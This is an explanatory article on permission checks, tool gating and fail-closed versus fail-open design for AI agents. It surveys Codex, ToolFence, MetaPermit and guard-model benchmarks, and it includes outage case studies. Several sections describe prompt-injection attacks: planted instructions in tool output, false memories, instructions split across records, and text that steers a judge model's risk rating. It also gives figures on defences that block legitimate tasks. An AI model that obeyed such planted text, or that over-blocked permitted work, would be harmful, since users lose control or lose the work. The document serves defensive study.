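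A sandbox allows harmful actions as well as useful ones inside its limits. Codex could delete every file in the project without leaving the permitted folder. To reduce this risk, OpenAI recommends the default mode only for folders under version control, where the user can restore earlier versions, and read-only mode elsewhere. Some paths stay read-only even inside a writable folder, including those for version control and for Codex's own settings. By changing these files, an agent could affect what happens later, much as it could with the automatic scripts that made "edits files" too broad a category.

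Users can choose the stricter "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and prompts the user about other commands. They can also turn off prompts but keep the sandbox, in which case its limits still apply and Codex can't request more access. Another setting removes both the sandbox and the prompts, and OpenAI calls it dangerous and advises against it.

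A Codex user can easily grant more network access than she intended. The feature that restricts connections to a list of approved sites is off by default, and if she enables the network without it, commands have unrestricted access to the internet. Turning on the feature doesn't enable the network by itself. If she enables both but lists no sites, commands can't reach any external site. Codex also blocks a site that she has both allowed and denied, and any connection whose address lookup fails or times out.

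Tools from MCP servers and connected apps don't fit neatly into this scheme, because the effects of a call may occur on someone else's computer. For these tools, Codex relies on labels. It can ask for approval when a tool's labels indicate side effects, and it always asks when a tool is labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. Codex would therefore still ask about the mislabelled ToolUniverse tool that deletes records. But ToolUniverse's default labels don't indicate side effects, so these rules wouldn't make Codex ask about a tool that has only those labels.

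Codex can also send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. The action doesn't run if this reviewer fails, times out or returns an answer Codex can't read. The reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't add a check on anything the sandbox allows.

### Hiding tools until someone authorises them

A framework can also hide a dangerous tool from the model until there is a reason to use it. Iyer and Babu (2026) propose one such method, risk-aware causal gating, in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. Each tool has a risk level of low, medium or high, and a medium-risk or high-risk tool becomes visible only once the authorisations listed for it exist. For example, the tool "transfer_funds" requires the fact "payment_confirmed", which a separate confirmation tool establishes.

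At each step, the method searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal. Let F be the tools that could take the next step in that sequence, s the facts established so far, ρ(t) the risk level of tool t and α(t) its list of required authorisations. The model can use only the tools in

V = {t ∈ F : ρ(t) = low, or α(t) ⊆ s}

If this leaves no tools, the method offers the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can do so, it offers no risky tool and requests outside help, which makes it fail-closed.

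The search also penalises risk. Each tool adds a penalty of 1 plus λ times its risk, where low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. A single high-risk step adds 1 + 4λ, while six low-risk steps add 6, so the search selects the six-step route if λ is above 1.25.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on simulated email, calendar and file tasks with 100 tools. Besides 102 ordinary tasks, they wrote 80 in which a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. They also planted instructions in the content that the tools returned, in three wordings for each of the 80 tasks, and used a simple program as the agent that obeyed these instructions whenever the target tool was visible. With λ at 2, the results were:

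| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Those needed and authorised | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods, but completion under the new method fell to 89% when λ was only 0.5. The search chose short routes through high-risk tools, the gate hid those tools, and the agent could not continue. Iyer and Babu also tested seven commercial and open models in place of the simple program, and the results for the last two methods were the same 25% and 0%. The authorisation step increased the average amount of text the models processed by about 17%.

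The 0% is unsurprising, because an agent can't call a tool that the framework has removed. The 25% comes from the design of the test, because 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut and the method without authorisation exposed the tool in exactly those 20. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this and list the lack of an independent benchmark as the most important gap. Their experiment confirms that the gate works as specified, but it can't measure how often real tasks would get stuck or real labels would be wrong.

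The gate's protection depends on how authorisations are established. When Iyer and Babu let planted text create the required fact, the success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the gate. They therefore require that only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation or a system check, can establish an authorisation. In their own benchmark, however, the fact "deletion_approved", which unlocks the tool for deleting a file, comes from the tool that reads the file. They say that such facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, but a designer who copied the table of tools without that safeguard would treat reading a file as approval to delete it.

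The formula also cannot represent a tool of unknown risk. Iyer and Babu had two people label the tools and used the higher level when the labels differed. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it only works for tools that someone has examined. If a developer marks a new payment tool "high" and leaves its list of authorisations empty, the gate lets it through, just as the coverage test allows a request with an empty R. The paper requires risky tools to have at least one authorisation, so a program should reject a medium-risk or high-risk tool whose list is empty.

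Once "payment_confirmed" is in place, the gate doesn't check the amount or the recipient. Iyer and Babu say the method doesn't prevent incorrect details or misuse after authorisation, and they leave risks from sequences of harmless tools to future work. An assistant with a confirmed payment could still send the money to the wrong supplier, so the payment tool would have to compare each transfer with what the user confirmed.

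## How can a system tell that it does not recognise a risk?

A fail-closed rule depends on the labels a classifier gives it. If the classifier labels the assistant's payment "opens web pages", the rule for unrecognised risks never applies. The protection therefore depends on how often the classifier detects that an action fits none of its categories, and most classifiers aren't designed to detect this.

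### A wrong label with 99% confidence

Many classifiers compute a score for each category and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If category i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the payment scores 6 for "opens web pages", 1 for "reads files" and 0 for both "edits files" and "deletes files". Softmax gives "opens web pages" a probability of about 99%. If every score were 10 lower, the payment would match all four categories badly, but the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 99% means that "opens web pages" fits far better than the other three categories, but not that it fits well. The four probabilities also add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

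Choosing a single category can also hide known risks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a collection of 32,460 conversations covering 15 categories of harm, where 35.17% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category. A classifier could instead give a separate yes or no for each category. But the payment may then get four "no" results, which leaves R empty, and every grant covers an empty R.

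### When to decline to answer

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to choose a category. Declining is now called the reject option. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and asking the user carries a penalty of t. If the most probable category has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore choose only if p is at least 1 − t, and otherwise ask. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a question, t is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%.

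No rule has a lower average loss than the reject option, provided the probabilities are correct. The probabilities for the payment are wrong, and 99% is well above the threshold, so the payment is not rejected. The reject option works when a classifier gives similar probabilities to several known categories, for instance for a command that might either edit or delete a file. It fails when an action resembles one known category but belongs to none.

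Chow's simple version also treats all errors as equally bad. In a permission system, mistaking a deletion for an edit is worse than the reverse. If allowing an unwanted deletion is 100 times as bad as asking a question, the system should ask even when the probability of a deletion is 3%, because the expected harm from going ahead is three times the harm from asking.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proposes a similar scheme with two thresholds. The system divides its trust in the agent's current information and plan by the risk of the action. It runs the action if the ratio is high, blocks it if the ratio is low, and lets the user decide if the ratio falls in between. But the formula needs a number for the action's risk, and an unrecognised action doesn't have one. A designer would have to make the system send such actions to the user before calculating the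 ratio.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an action is

Open-set recognition, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined in 2013, lets a classifier sort inputs into known categories and reject those that belong to none. A simple classifier might separate web requests from everything else with a single boundary. It then counts every point on one side as a web request, however far that point is from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues called the danger of labelling the region far from the training examples "open space risk". Their method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that web requests occupy a slab instead of everything on one side of a boundary. The slab still extends without limit in other directions, so some unfamiliar inputs fall inside it.

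Out-of-distribution detection tests only whether an input differs from the training data, and it can run as a separate check before an existing classifier. One method represents each action as a list of numbers and measures its distance to the nearest training example. The designer sets a distance limit that only a small share of ordinary actions exceed, such as 2%. Setting the limit requires no examples of unrecognised risks, but without such examples the designer can't estimate how many of those risks the check will catch.

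A classifier can combine this check with the reject option:

```
function classify(action):
    if distance to nearest training example > limit:
        return {unknown}
    R = {}
    for each category c in K:
        if p(c) > 0.95: add c to R
        else if p(c) > 0.05: add "unknown" to R
    if R is empty: return {unknown}
    return R
```

Here p(c) comes from a separate yes-or-no question about each category, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. An empty R becomes "unknown", so harmless actions need their own category, such as "no side effects".

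This classifier may still miss the payment, because a risky action can look familiar. A payment through a website can look almost identical to the web requests in the training data and differ only in its consequences. Meanwhile, a harmless command in a rare programming language may be far from every example. The distance is more useful if the numbers describe effects, such as whether a request changes an account or spends money. But the designer then has to think of those effects in advance, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

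### "Cannot determine" is not a category to approve

A classifier can also have an explicit label for uncertain cases, such as OpenHands' UNKNOWN level. If the classifier is a language model, adding the label may take only a line in its instructions. The label helps only when the model uses it, and a model that confidently mistakes a payment for a web page is unlikely to use it.

Designers sometimes add an "other" category instead, which looks similar but has the opposite effect if users can approve it. Suppose "other" belongs to K, and the assistant first uses it for changing the screen brightness. The user clicks "always allow", which adds "other" to the grant and so approves every risk that has no named category. When the assistant later tries to pay the invoice, the classifier returns "other" and the payment goes through.

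A classifier trained on an "other" category may also miss new risks. The category contains past examples that didn't fit elsewhere, so the classifier learns to recognise more of the same kinds, and a new risk may not resemble any of them. A system can safely let the user approve one unrecognised action after showing her exactly what that action will do, but it should not offer to remember the approval for everything labelled "other".

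### Tests on unfamiliar categories

Guard models are classifiers that check a language model's inputs or outputs. Several recent tests measured how well they handle harms outside the categories in their training data.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports the most direct of these experiments. The researchers picked four topics at random, removed every example of them from the training data and trained the guard again. They then compared it with a guard trained on all the data. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught:

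| Topic | Included in training | Removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The paper concludes that the guard learned general signs of harm and not just the vocabulary of each topic. That may be right, but some of the removed topics were closely related to topics in the remaining data. For example, the researchers left in another category for causing material harm through misinformation. The score collapsed on copyright violations, where a request may look like an ordinary request for a text. The guard also returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so it can stop an unfamiliar harm but can't report that the harm is unfamiliar.

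*HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate computers and tests it on 6,400 queries, half of them safe and half unsafe. The guard wrongly rejected 108 safe queries and missed 596 unsafe ones. It caught 96.54% of the queries about malicious code and 95.14% of those about dangerous operations, but only 69.22% of those involving sensitive information and 42.95% of those involving resource abuse. The overall accuracy of 88.89% does not show this gap. A permission system that relied on the guard would fail open in more than half the cases of resource abuse.

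The gap can be wider when an organisation has its own rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested general-purpose guards on six risk categories for California State University. Five versions of Llama Guard averaged between 0.270 and 0.673 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the newest did not score highest. One version each of ShieldGemma and MDJudge scored 0.000 in all six categories. LLM Guard had the highest average of these models, at 0.822.

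In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard to report risks that are missing from its list. They used about 87,000 examples of text and images, sorted into 11 categories with 28 subcategories. The guard receives the list of categories with each example, but the training program randomly deletes some categories. If the correct category is gone, the guard has to answer that the risk is not on the list and suggest a name for it. The guard earns half a point for correctly judging whether the risk is listed, and up to another half for the correct category or a name with a similar meaning. If it misjudges whether the risk is listed, it earns no points for the category.

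A suggested name would improve an approval prompt, since "this may spend money" is more useful than "unknown risk". Yu and colleagues report that their method improved the detection of unlisted risks by 52.6%, but that figure doesn't show how many such risks the guard still misses. Deleting a category from the list only imitates a new risk, because other training examples still include the same harm with its label. The guard also assigns categories only after it has classified something as unsafe. If it rated the payment "safe", it would not check whether the risk was on the list.

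### ToolFence denies when in doubt

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) avoids part of the problem by listing what a task needs instead of what could go wrong. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities. Each one specifies a tool, the permitted sources of its sensitive arguments and the number of times the agent may use it. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the list allows one $100 transfer to BillPay. An ordinary program then compares every tool call with the list. If an attacker's message persuades the agent to pay someone else, the program blocks the transfer because the recipient doesn't match.

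A call may also need a capability that isn't on the list, for example when the agent has to search a cloud drive for a file and nobody foresaw this step. The missing entry shows that the call is unforeseen, so ToolFence doesn't need a classifier to detect it. A second language model, the judge, then decides whether to add the capability, with instructions to deny when unsure. The judge can also review individual calls, and in one mode it may answer that it needs more evidence. This answer holds the call back, and the judge can name a read-only tool that would supply the missing fact, much as XACML's Indeterminate verdict can list missing attributes.

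To measure what the judge contributes, Li and colleagues removed it in one of their tests. The agent used the model Llama 3.3 70B and faced attacks through planted text and false memories:

| Setup | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Judge calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 |
| List without a judge | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| List with a judge | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 |
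| Judge for every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 |

Without the judge, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence, and Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed list "fails closed too aggressively". Adding the judge raised task completion by 8.5 percentage points, while successful attacks rose by only 0.3. Asking the judge about every call was worse on all three measures.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the judge refuses a legitimate request. They did test the limits on a capability after the system had granted it. With all the limits in place, the program accepted all 227 legitimate calls and 5 of the 285 unauthorised ones, but this doesn't measure the judge's decisions. The nearest substitute is task completion when nobody is attacking, which fell across four benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.3 points with Qwen3-max and by 1.0 to 2.3 points with Llama. These are net figures, so the defence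 could have wrongly blocked more tasks than they suggest if it helped with others.

Instructing the judge to deny when unsure has no effect when the judge is confident but wrong. In the hardest benchmark, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful action looked like a necessary step in the user's task. Attacks still succeeded in 20.1% to 38.3% of cases, depending on the model. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the judge approving overly broad capabilities.

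### MetaPermit has to choose high or low

In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes each tool call, and a fixed policy determines whether to allow it. The model answers five questions, each from a short list of options: whether the user wants an action at all, how clear her goal is, whether the risk is high or low, whether the tool serves her goal, and whether the arguments fit her request. The policy applies the first rule that matches and denies the call if none does. If the program can't read the model's output, it substitutes the most suspicious answers, which also leads to a denial.

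The design fails closed when the model's output is broken, but not when the model doesn't recognise a risk. The model can label a goal "ambiguous" or "incomprehensible", but it can only label a risk "high" or "low". Suppose the user tells the assistant to "deal with anything urgent in the project", and it tries to pay the invoice. The model may reasonably label the goal ambiguous and the payment and its details as fitting the request. The policy then denies the payment if the model rates the risk "high" and allows it if the model rates the risk "low". Adding a third value for undetermined risk, and a rule that denies any action with that value, would fix this. Ma and colleagues designed the policy so that others can add or refine attributes.

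They tested MetaPermit on 7,545 attack cases. With the model Qwen3-235B, successful attacks fell from 26.49% to zero. The share of user tasks that the agent completed during these attacks varied widely:

| Type of task | No defence | MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65.18% | 77.11% |
| Slack messages | 67.43% | 50.10% |
| Travel | 54.43% | 69.57% |
| Banking | 70.56% | 65.00% |
| Shopping | 45.11% | 9.33% |
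| Daily life | 61.00% | 14.80% |
| GitHub | 69.11% | 19.22% |
| All cases | 62.37% | 50.13% |

The last three types come from a newer benchmark with longer, more open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. MetaPermit probably blocks many of these steps because they don't follow directly from the user's request. Not every failed task contains a wrongly blocked call, since an agent may also give up after a correct refusal. MetaPermit did better on shopping, daily life and GitHub than the two other defences in the study, which in most cases completed almost none of these tasks.

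The agent completed fewer tasks when the same model allowed or denied calls directly. In a smaller comparison with Qwen3-235B, it completed 12.75% of tasks under this direct judge and 29.25% under MetaPermit. Explaining a refusal also raised task completion. When Ma and colleagues reran 70 attack cases in which MetaPermit had blocked a call, the agent completed 60.00% of the tasks with an explanation, 52.86% with a generic refusal and 50.00% with no refusal message.

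Ma and colleagues also submitted 50 requests 20 times each. All five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of the requests. The final decision stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% for the direct judge. The fixed policy therefore removes some of the variation, but more than half the requests still received both an "allow" and a "deny" in different runs. A system could ask the model several times and treat disagreement as "unknown", but this requires extra model calls and misses errors that the model makes consistently.

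In another test, they gave the model 95 malicious calls together with planted text that told it which answers would get a call approved. The text changed the model's risk rating from "high" to "low" in 16.8% of cases, more often than it changed any other answer. The policy still blocked all 95 calls, because the model still judged that they didn't fit the user's request. Apparently, an attacker can more easily disguise an action's danger than make the action look like something the user asked for.

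### 218 alarms for 20 unrecognised risks

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unrecognised risks are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 carry an unrecognised risk. A detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other calls | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |
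| Total | about 218 | about 9,782 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 alarms are real, about 8%, and two of the 20 risky calls go through without an alarm. Catching all 20 would raise the proportion of real alarms to only 9%. Halving the rate of false alarms to 1% instead would raise it to 15%.

Published scores can overstate the share of alarms that would be correct in use, because test sets often contain as many unsafe examples as safe ones. When HazardAuditor was tested on new categories, 96.01% of its alarms were correct. It caught 81.28% of the unsafe queries and flagged about 3.4% of the safe ones. At the same rates, 10,000 calls, 20 of them unsafe, would produce about 16 correct alarms and 337 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct.

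### Fixed rules before model judgement

Fixed rules match only what they list, but they always give the same result for the same action, and the system can detect when no rule matches. It can then treat the action as unknown, which OpenHands' sample analyser does not do.

A model can recognise a payment under an unfamiliar tool name or in another language without a rule written for that case. Fixed patterns are particularly weak where harmful actions have no distinctive wording, and *StepShield* (2026) gives attacks through software suppliers as an example. But a model's wrong answer looks the same as a right one, so the program that receives it gets no equivalent of the "no rule matched" result that a rule-based system can return.

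The allowlist and the detector work better in sequence. Suppose a fixed allowlist approves 9,000 of the 10,000 calls because it precisely identifies them as harmless, and all 20 risky calls are among the remaining 1,000. If the detector examines only those 1,000, it still catches 18 of the 20 risky calls but wrongly flags only about 20 of the other 980, so nearly half its alarms are real. In practice, the remaining calls would be harder to judge, so the false alarm rate would probably rise. At 10%, there would be 98 false alarms, still about half as many as without the allowlist. The calculation fails if the allowlist has an entry as broad as "any web request", which would approve the payment before the detector examined it.

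## When is refusing the wrong default?

A policy engine can still return a verdict when one of its rules fails. But when the whole engine crashes, times out or loses its network connection, the program waiting for it gets no verdict and has to either allow or refuse every request until someone repairs the engine.

Suppose the assistant's checker stops working on the day the hosting invoice is due. If the assistant doesn't pay, the user may owe a late fee or lose her website. If it does pay and the invoice is forged, she loses the money.

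### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm it would then do, and B the benefit of a legitimate request. Allowing the request gains B with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p. Refusing it gains and loses nothing. On average, allowing is better if

(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B / (B + H)

If paying on time saves a €10 fee and paying a forged invoice would cost €10,000, the program should pay only if fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests is forged. The exact threshold is 10/10,010.

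B is the value of acting now, which can be much less than the value of the request. If the invoice is due at midnight and the checker will be running again in an hour, refusing does almost no harm. But a refusal can also cause damage, which adds to B. It may take the website offline or lead people to switch off the protection altogether, as some projects did when Docker's filter broke their containers.

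| Request while the checker is down | B | H | Allow if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice and avoid a late fee | €10 | €10,000 | 0.1% |
| Pay the invoice and keep the website online | €2,000 | €10,000 | 17% |
| Use a service without a check on usage limits | €10 | €1 | 91% |

Refusal is the wrong default when wrongly blocking a request does more harm than wrongly allowing one. A company that fails to enforce a usage limit for an hour gives away some computing time, whereas one that refuses every request stops its customers' work. Refusal can be wrong even when allowing access could do serious harm. A doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's allergy record may do more harm than a stranger who reads it.

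### When nobody knows p or H

For an unrecognised risk, a designer knows neither p nor H, and plausible guesses can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the designer thinks that p is between 0.01% and 1%, and H is between €1,000 and €100,000. If B is €10, the low guesses give a threshold of about 1%, far above p, so the program should allow the request. The high guesses give a threshold of about 0.01%, far below p, so the program should refuse it.

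H is also an average, and a few very large losses can dominate it. If one harmful request in 100 costs €5 million, those cases alone add €50,000 to the average. A record of 50 past incidents would probably contain no such case, so the designer could calculate H carefully from real data and still get a figure that is much too low.

Limiting the possible damage makes the rule usable again. If the bank refuses any payment above €100, the designer knows one forged invoice can't cost more than that, and the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%. The limit has to work while the checker is down, which is a reason to let the bank enforce it.

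### What an attacker does to the odds

Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million requests are harmful, so p is 0.001%, well below the 0.1% threshold. The checker also fails by accident on one request in 1,000. If these accidents affect harmful and legitimate requests alike, p is still 0.001% among the unchecked requests, and the program should allow them. The calculation changes if someone can make the check fail on purpose.

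Now suppose attackers can make the checker fail on all 1,000 harmful requests. The unchecked requests then consist of those 1,000 and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so about 1% are harmful, which is ten times the threshold. A checker failure is now evidence that the request is harmful, and a program that still uses the old figure for p will let all 1,000 harmful requests through.

The same applies if a system allows actions labelled "unknown", because attackers can then benefit from disguising harmful actions. A designer who measures p while the system refuses unknown actions learns little about what attackers would send if it allowed them.

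Refusing by default lets an attacker who can disable the checker stop all the work that depends on it. That may be all a saboteur wants, although a thief would gain little from it. The case for refusal is therefore strongest where allowing a harmful request would be worse than interrupting the work.

### Failing open as a catalogued weakness

The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-636* covers products designed to respond to an error by entering a less secure state when a more secure one is available, for example by applying the most permissive access rules. Designers typically do this to keep the product working ("fail functional"), which reduces administration and support costs.

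One of MITRE's examples is a network switch, which normally uses a table to send data only to the machine that should receive it. If the table overflows, the switch may send the data to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. The network keeps working, so its users see no sign of a problem. MITRE suggests limiting how many table entries each connection can fill, so that one connection can't fill the whole table and the others keep working normally.

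Counts of this weakness vary with the database. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists 129 vulnerability records, while an unofficial page also titled *CWE-636* lists 69. The larger count includes duplicates, such as a withdrawn record about OpenClaw, an AI agent program whose link to a chat service could fail open if the channel's type was missing. Only one of the 69 is on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

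On the unofficial page, 58 of the 69 records date from a single year, probably more because people changed how they label vulnerabilities than because the weakness suddenly spread. MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report design flaws of this kind publicly because they are hard to fix. The records show that failing open causes real vulnerabilities, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how many.

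### What OWASP's 769,581 occurrences measure

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The 2025 edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, adds a category in tenth place, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which includes failing open. OWASP Top 1000's *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions*, an unofficial guide, lists 769,581 occurrences in this category. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (rprescottstearns, 2026) lists 1,839,701 for broken access control, the top category.

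These numbers come from tests of more than 2.8 million applications, not from counts of attacks. Several organisations gave OWASP the results, and OWASP asked them how many applications contained each weakness at least once. An application with 4,000 instances of a weakness therefore counts the same as one with four. An application with several different weaknesses from the category presumably counts more than once, so 769,581 is probably higher than the number of distinct applications.

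The figure also covers much more than failing open. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category's 24 weaknesses, which include dividing by zero, revealing sensitive information in an error message and having no custom error page. Another is the null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use data that isn't there and usually crashes. If that program is a checker, the crash may keep everyone out, so the total includes faults that close systems as well as faults that open them.

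Expert opinion also helped put the category on the list. OWASP chooses eight of its ten categories from test data and two from a survey of practitioners. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, a repost of a news article, reports that project leader Brian Glas credited this category's entry to the survey of 221 experts, not to data on existing vulnerabilities. In a statement to SecurityBrief US, he credits both. The votes are reasonable evidence that people who test software worry about these faults. They don't show whether failing open does more harm than refusing, because the survey covers only one side of that comparison.

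### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

The harm from refusing requests tends to be recorded in outage reports instead of vulnerability databases. Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces the full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

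On 29 May 2025, Google added a quota check to Service Control. The code couldn't handle missing values, but nobody noticed during the gradual rollout because no policy used the check yet. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, hit a null pointer and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted. Requests failed because the program that had to approve them wasn't running.

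Google (2025) says the outage lasted three hours and lists about 70 affected cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Meet and eight other workplace products. Ventrata reported problems with its web checkout orders and payment processing. The outage also disabled the page where Google announces outages, so the first public notice took about an hour. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

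Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new check had a "red button" to switch it off, and the engineers had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A checker that fails closed therefore needs a careful restart as well as a repair, because the requests and restarts that built up during the failure can bring it down again.

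Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. The decision rule supports this for quotas, since a few hours of excess use does far less harm than a global outage. But Service Control also checks authorisation, which the promise doesn't explicitly exclude. If that check failed open, a crash could expose customers' data. Google presumably doesn't intend this, and isolating the parts lets it give each check its own default. MITRE recommends the same kind of division as a remedy for failing open.

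Google also promised to roll out policy changes gradually, with time to detect errors. This may help more than either default, because if a fault reaches one region at a time, the system has to fall back on its default for far fewer requests.

An earlier outage had a different cause. *Google Cloud CRITICAL* (2021) reproduces a Google report on a fault in internal access control lists that kept some of the company's own service accounts out of its production systems. The problem lasted intermittently for 10 hours and 45 minutes. The checks apparently worked but used faulty lists, so a rule about missing verdicts would have made no difference.

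### A failing safety filter

A similar failure affected Google's AI models on 27 February 2026. All Gemini models rely on a safety filtering service, and a configuration change made this service fail on certain requests (Google Cloud, 2026). The service lost capacity, and customers received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The failure also affected Google's customer support service and its tools for building chatbots.

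Google doesn't describe the filter as fail-closed, and the overload may have stopped requests without anyone choosing that outcome. But the remedies differ from those of 2025. Google promised stricter checks on configuration changes and better alerts, but not a way to run the models without the filter. This fits the decision rule if Google thinks unfiltered answers could do serious harm, particularly since attackers would have a reason to overload a filter that failed open.

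### Kubernetes changed its default

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, can send a change, such as starting a new program, to an outside checker before accepting it. The connection to the checker is called an admission webhook. Administrators use a setting called failurePolicy to choose what happens if the checker doesn't respond properly. "Ignore" lets the change proceed without the check, and "Fail" rejects it.

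Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that version 1 of the webhook interface changed the default from "Ignore" to "Fail". The new interface became available in Kubernetes 1.16 and mandatory in 1.22, which removed the old one. A configuration file that omitted the setting therefore became stricter when its owner moved it to the new interface. Kubernetes gave administrators several releases to prepare for this kind of silent tightening, which Landlock's designers avoided.

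The new interface also cut the default waiting time from 30 seconds to 10, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes 1.22 deprecated APIs*. A slow checker now delays other work less, but under "Fail", a checker that needs 15 seconds blocks changes it would previously have approved.

Some projects override the default of refusing. KEDA, which adjusts how many copies of a program run, uses webhooks to check changes to its settings. According to *admission webhooks*, in KEDA's version 2.12 documentation, these webhooks use "Ignore" so that an unavailable checker doesn't block changes. That is reasonable if the check mainly catches configuration mistakes that someone can correct later, but it would be a poor choice for a check that keeps untrusted programs off the machines.

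"Fail" can also create a circular dependency when the checker runs on the system it protects. The system needs the checker's approval to start, but the checker can't run until the system has started. The blogger zwindler describes an upgrade after which Kubernetes tried to create a new network setting on its first start. The policy checker Kyverno, configured with "Fail", intercepted the request. Administrators can avoid this deadlock by exempting the few operations that the system needs in order to start, but each exemption also creates a way to bypass the check.

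### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers are a long-running example of failing open. The authority that issued a website's certificate can revoke it before it expires, for instance if someone steals the website's secret key. Traditionally, a browser could check with the authority during each connection whether the certificate had been revoked. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, which engineers call soft-fail.

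If browsers had refused to connect whenever they couldn't reach a certificate authority, a fault at one large authority could have made millions of websites unreachable. Hotel guests would also have had trouble getting online, because the browser would have needed to contact the authority before it could safely open the hotel's login page, but couldn't have reached the authority until the guest logged in.

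But soft-fail gives little protection against an attacker with a stolen key, which is the situation that matters most. To impersonate the website, the attacker usually needs control over part of the victim's connection, and that control often lets them block the revocation check too. The check then fails mainly when it is needed, as in the calculation with 1,000 harmful requests.

Browser makers have largely avoided the choice by removing the live check. Chrome and Firefox download lists of revoked certificates in advance, so if a download fails, the browser still has the previous list. A website can also send a recent statement from the authority along with its certificate. Authorities can also make certificates expire sooner. Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, offers certificates that last about six days, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen key. Browsers reject expired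 certificates, so this approach fails closed, but only after several days in which the website's owner can obtain a new one. A longer fault at the authority would still take the website offline.

### Allowing reads while refusing writes

When its checker is down, a system could let people read data but refuse any attempt to change it. The user could still open an invoice, but the assistant couldn't make a payment or delete a file.

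This protects data from damage but not from disclosure. If a stranger copies a salary file during the outage, no repair can undo that. The design therefore suits public documents and product catalogues much better than medical records.

The system also has to distinguish reads from writes while its checker is down. A short fixed list of harmless operations can do this, but a general label such as "read" is risky for an AI agent because the agent can leak private data just by opening a web page. A classifier that normally catches such cases may be part of the failed checker.

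### Remembering recent verdicts

Another option is to store each verdict for a short time and use it if the checker stops answering:

```
function decide(request):
    verdict = ask the checker, waiting at most 2 seconds
    if a verdict arrived:
        store it with the request's details and the time
        return verdict
    old = stored verdict for exactly these details
    if old is "allow" and is under 10 minutes old:
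        return allow
    return deny
```

Reusing stored approvals fits the fail-closed principle well, because the program still refuses any request that the checker has not approved before. The risk is that a stored approval remains in use after the permission behind it has ended. If a company dismisses an employee during the outage, she can keep opening the same files for up to 10 minutes.

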